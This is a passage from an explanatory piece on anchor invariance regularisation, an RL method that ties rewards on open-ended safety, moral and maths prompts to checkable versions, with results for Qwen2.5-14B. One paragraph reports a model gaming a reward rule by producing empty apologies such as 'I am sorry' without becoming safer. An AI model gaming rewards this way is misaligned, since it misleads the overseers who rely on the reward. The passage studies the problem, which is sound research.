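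Wang and colleagues' method, anchor invariance regularisation, replaces the penalty with (R₂ − R₁)² but treats R₁ as a constant when computing the gradient. The penalty therefore acts directly only on R₂, with the checkable version as the anchor. The two versions share weights, so a change in one can still affect the other indirectly.

They trained Qwen2.5-14B with each objective and tested it on new groups of prompts written with different models and procedures. The table gives the share of groups in which the model handled every version correctly.

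| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with the symmetric penalty | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with the anchored penalty | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

On safety prompts like those in training, the symmetric penalty cut the share from 71.2 to 35.4 per cent, while the anchored penalty raised it to 84.6 per cent. In maths, the symmetric penalty did little harm, probably because a program can check most versions and their rewards are about equally reliable. These results fit the explanation, but they combine checkable and open-ended prompts, so they do not show directly that the checkable ones got worse.

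Wang and colleagues also found that the anchored penalty brought the representations of different versions of a problem closer together. This is weak evidence that the model treats the versions as the same problem, because models can make the same predictions with different distances between their representations.

In a harsher test, they replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a rule that gave full reward for phrases such as "I am sorry". Under ordinary training, the model learned to earn this reward without becoming safer. With the anchored penalty, it also earned the reward, but a separate judge rated its behaviour as much safer. The penalty alone does not fully explain this. It depends only on average rewards, so an empty apology and a careful refusal that earn the same reward incur the same penalty. The improvement probably came from what the model learned on the checkable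 prompts, with the penalty slowing its exploitation of the rule.

Comparing rewards across prompts also requires a common scale. A Bradley-Terry reward model lacks one, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the model's training loss. With such a model, the penalty could push performance on open-ended prompts towards an arbitrary level.

Developers must also decide which prompts to group together. A nurse and a person in crisis might ask about the same dose of a drug in nearly the same words, but they need different answers. Grouping these prompts and rewarding the same answer to both would train the model to ignore the distinction.
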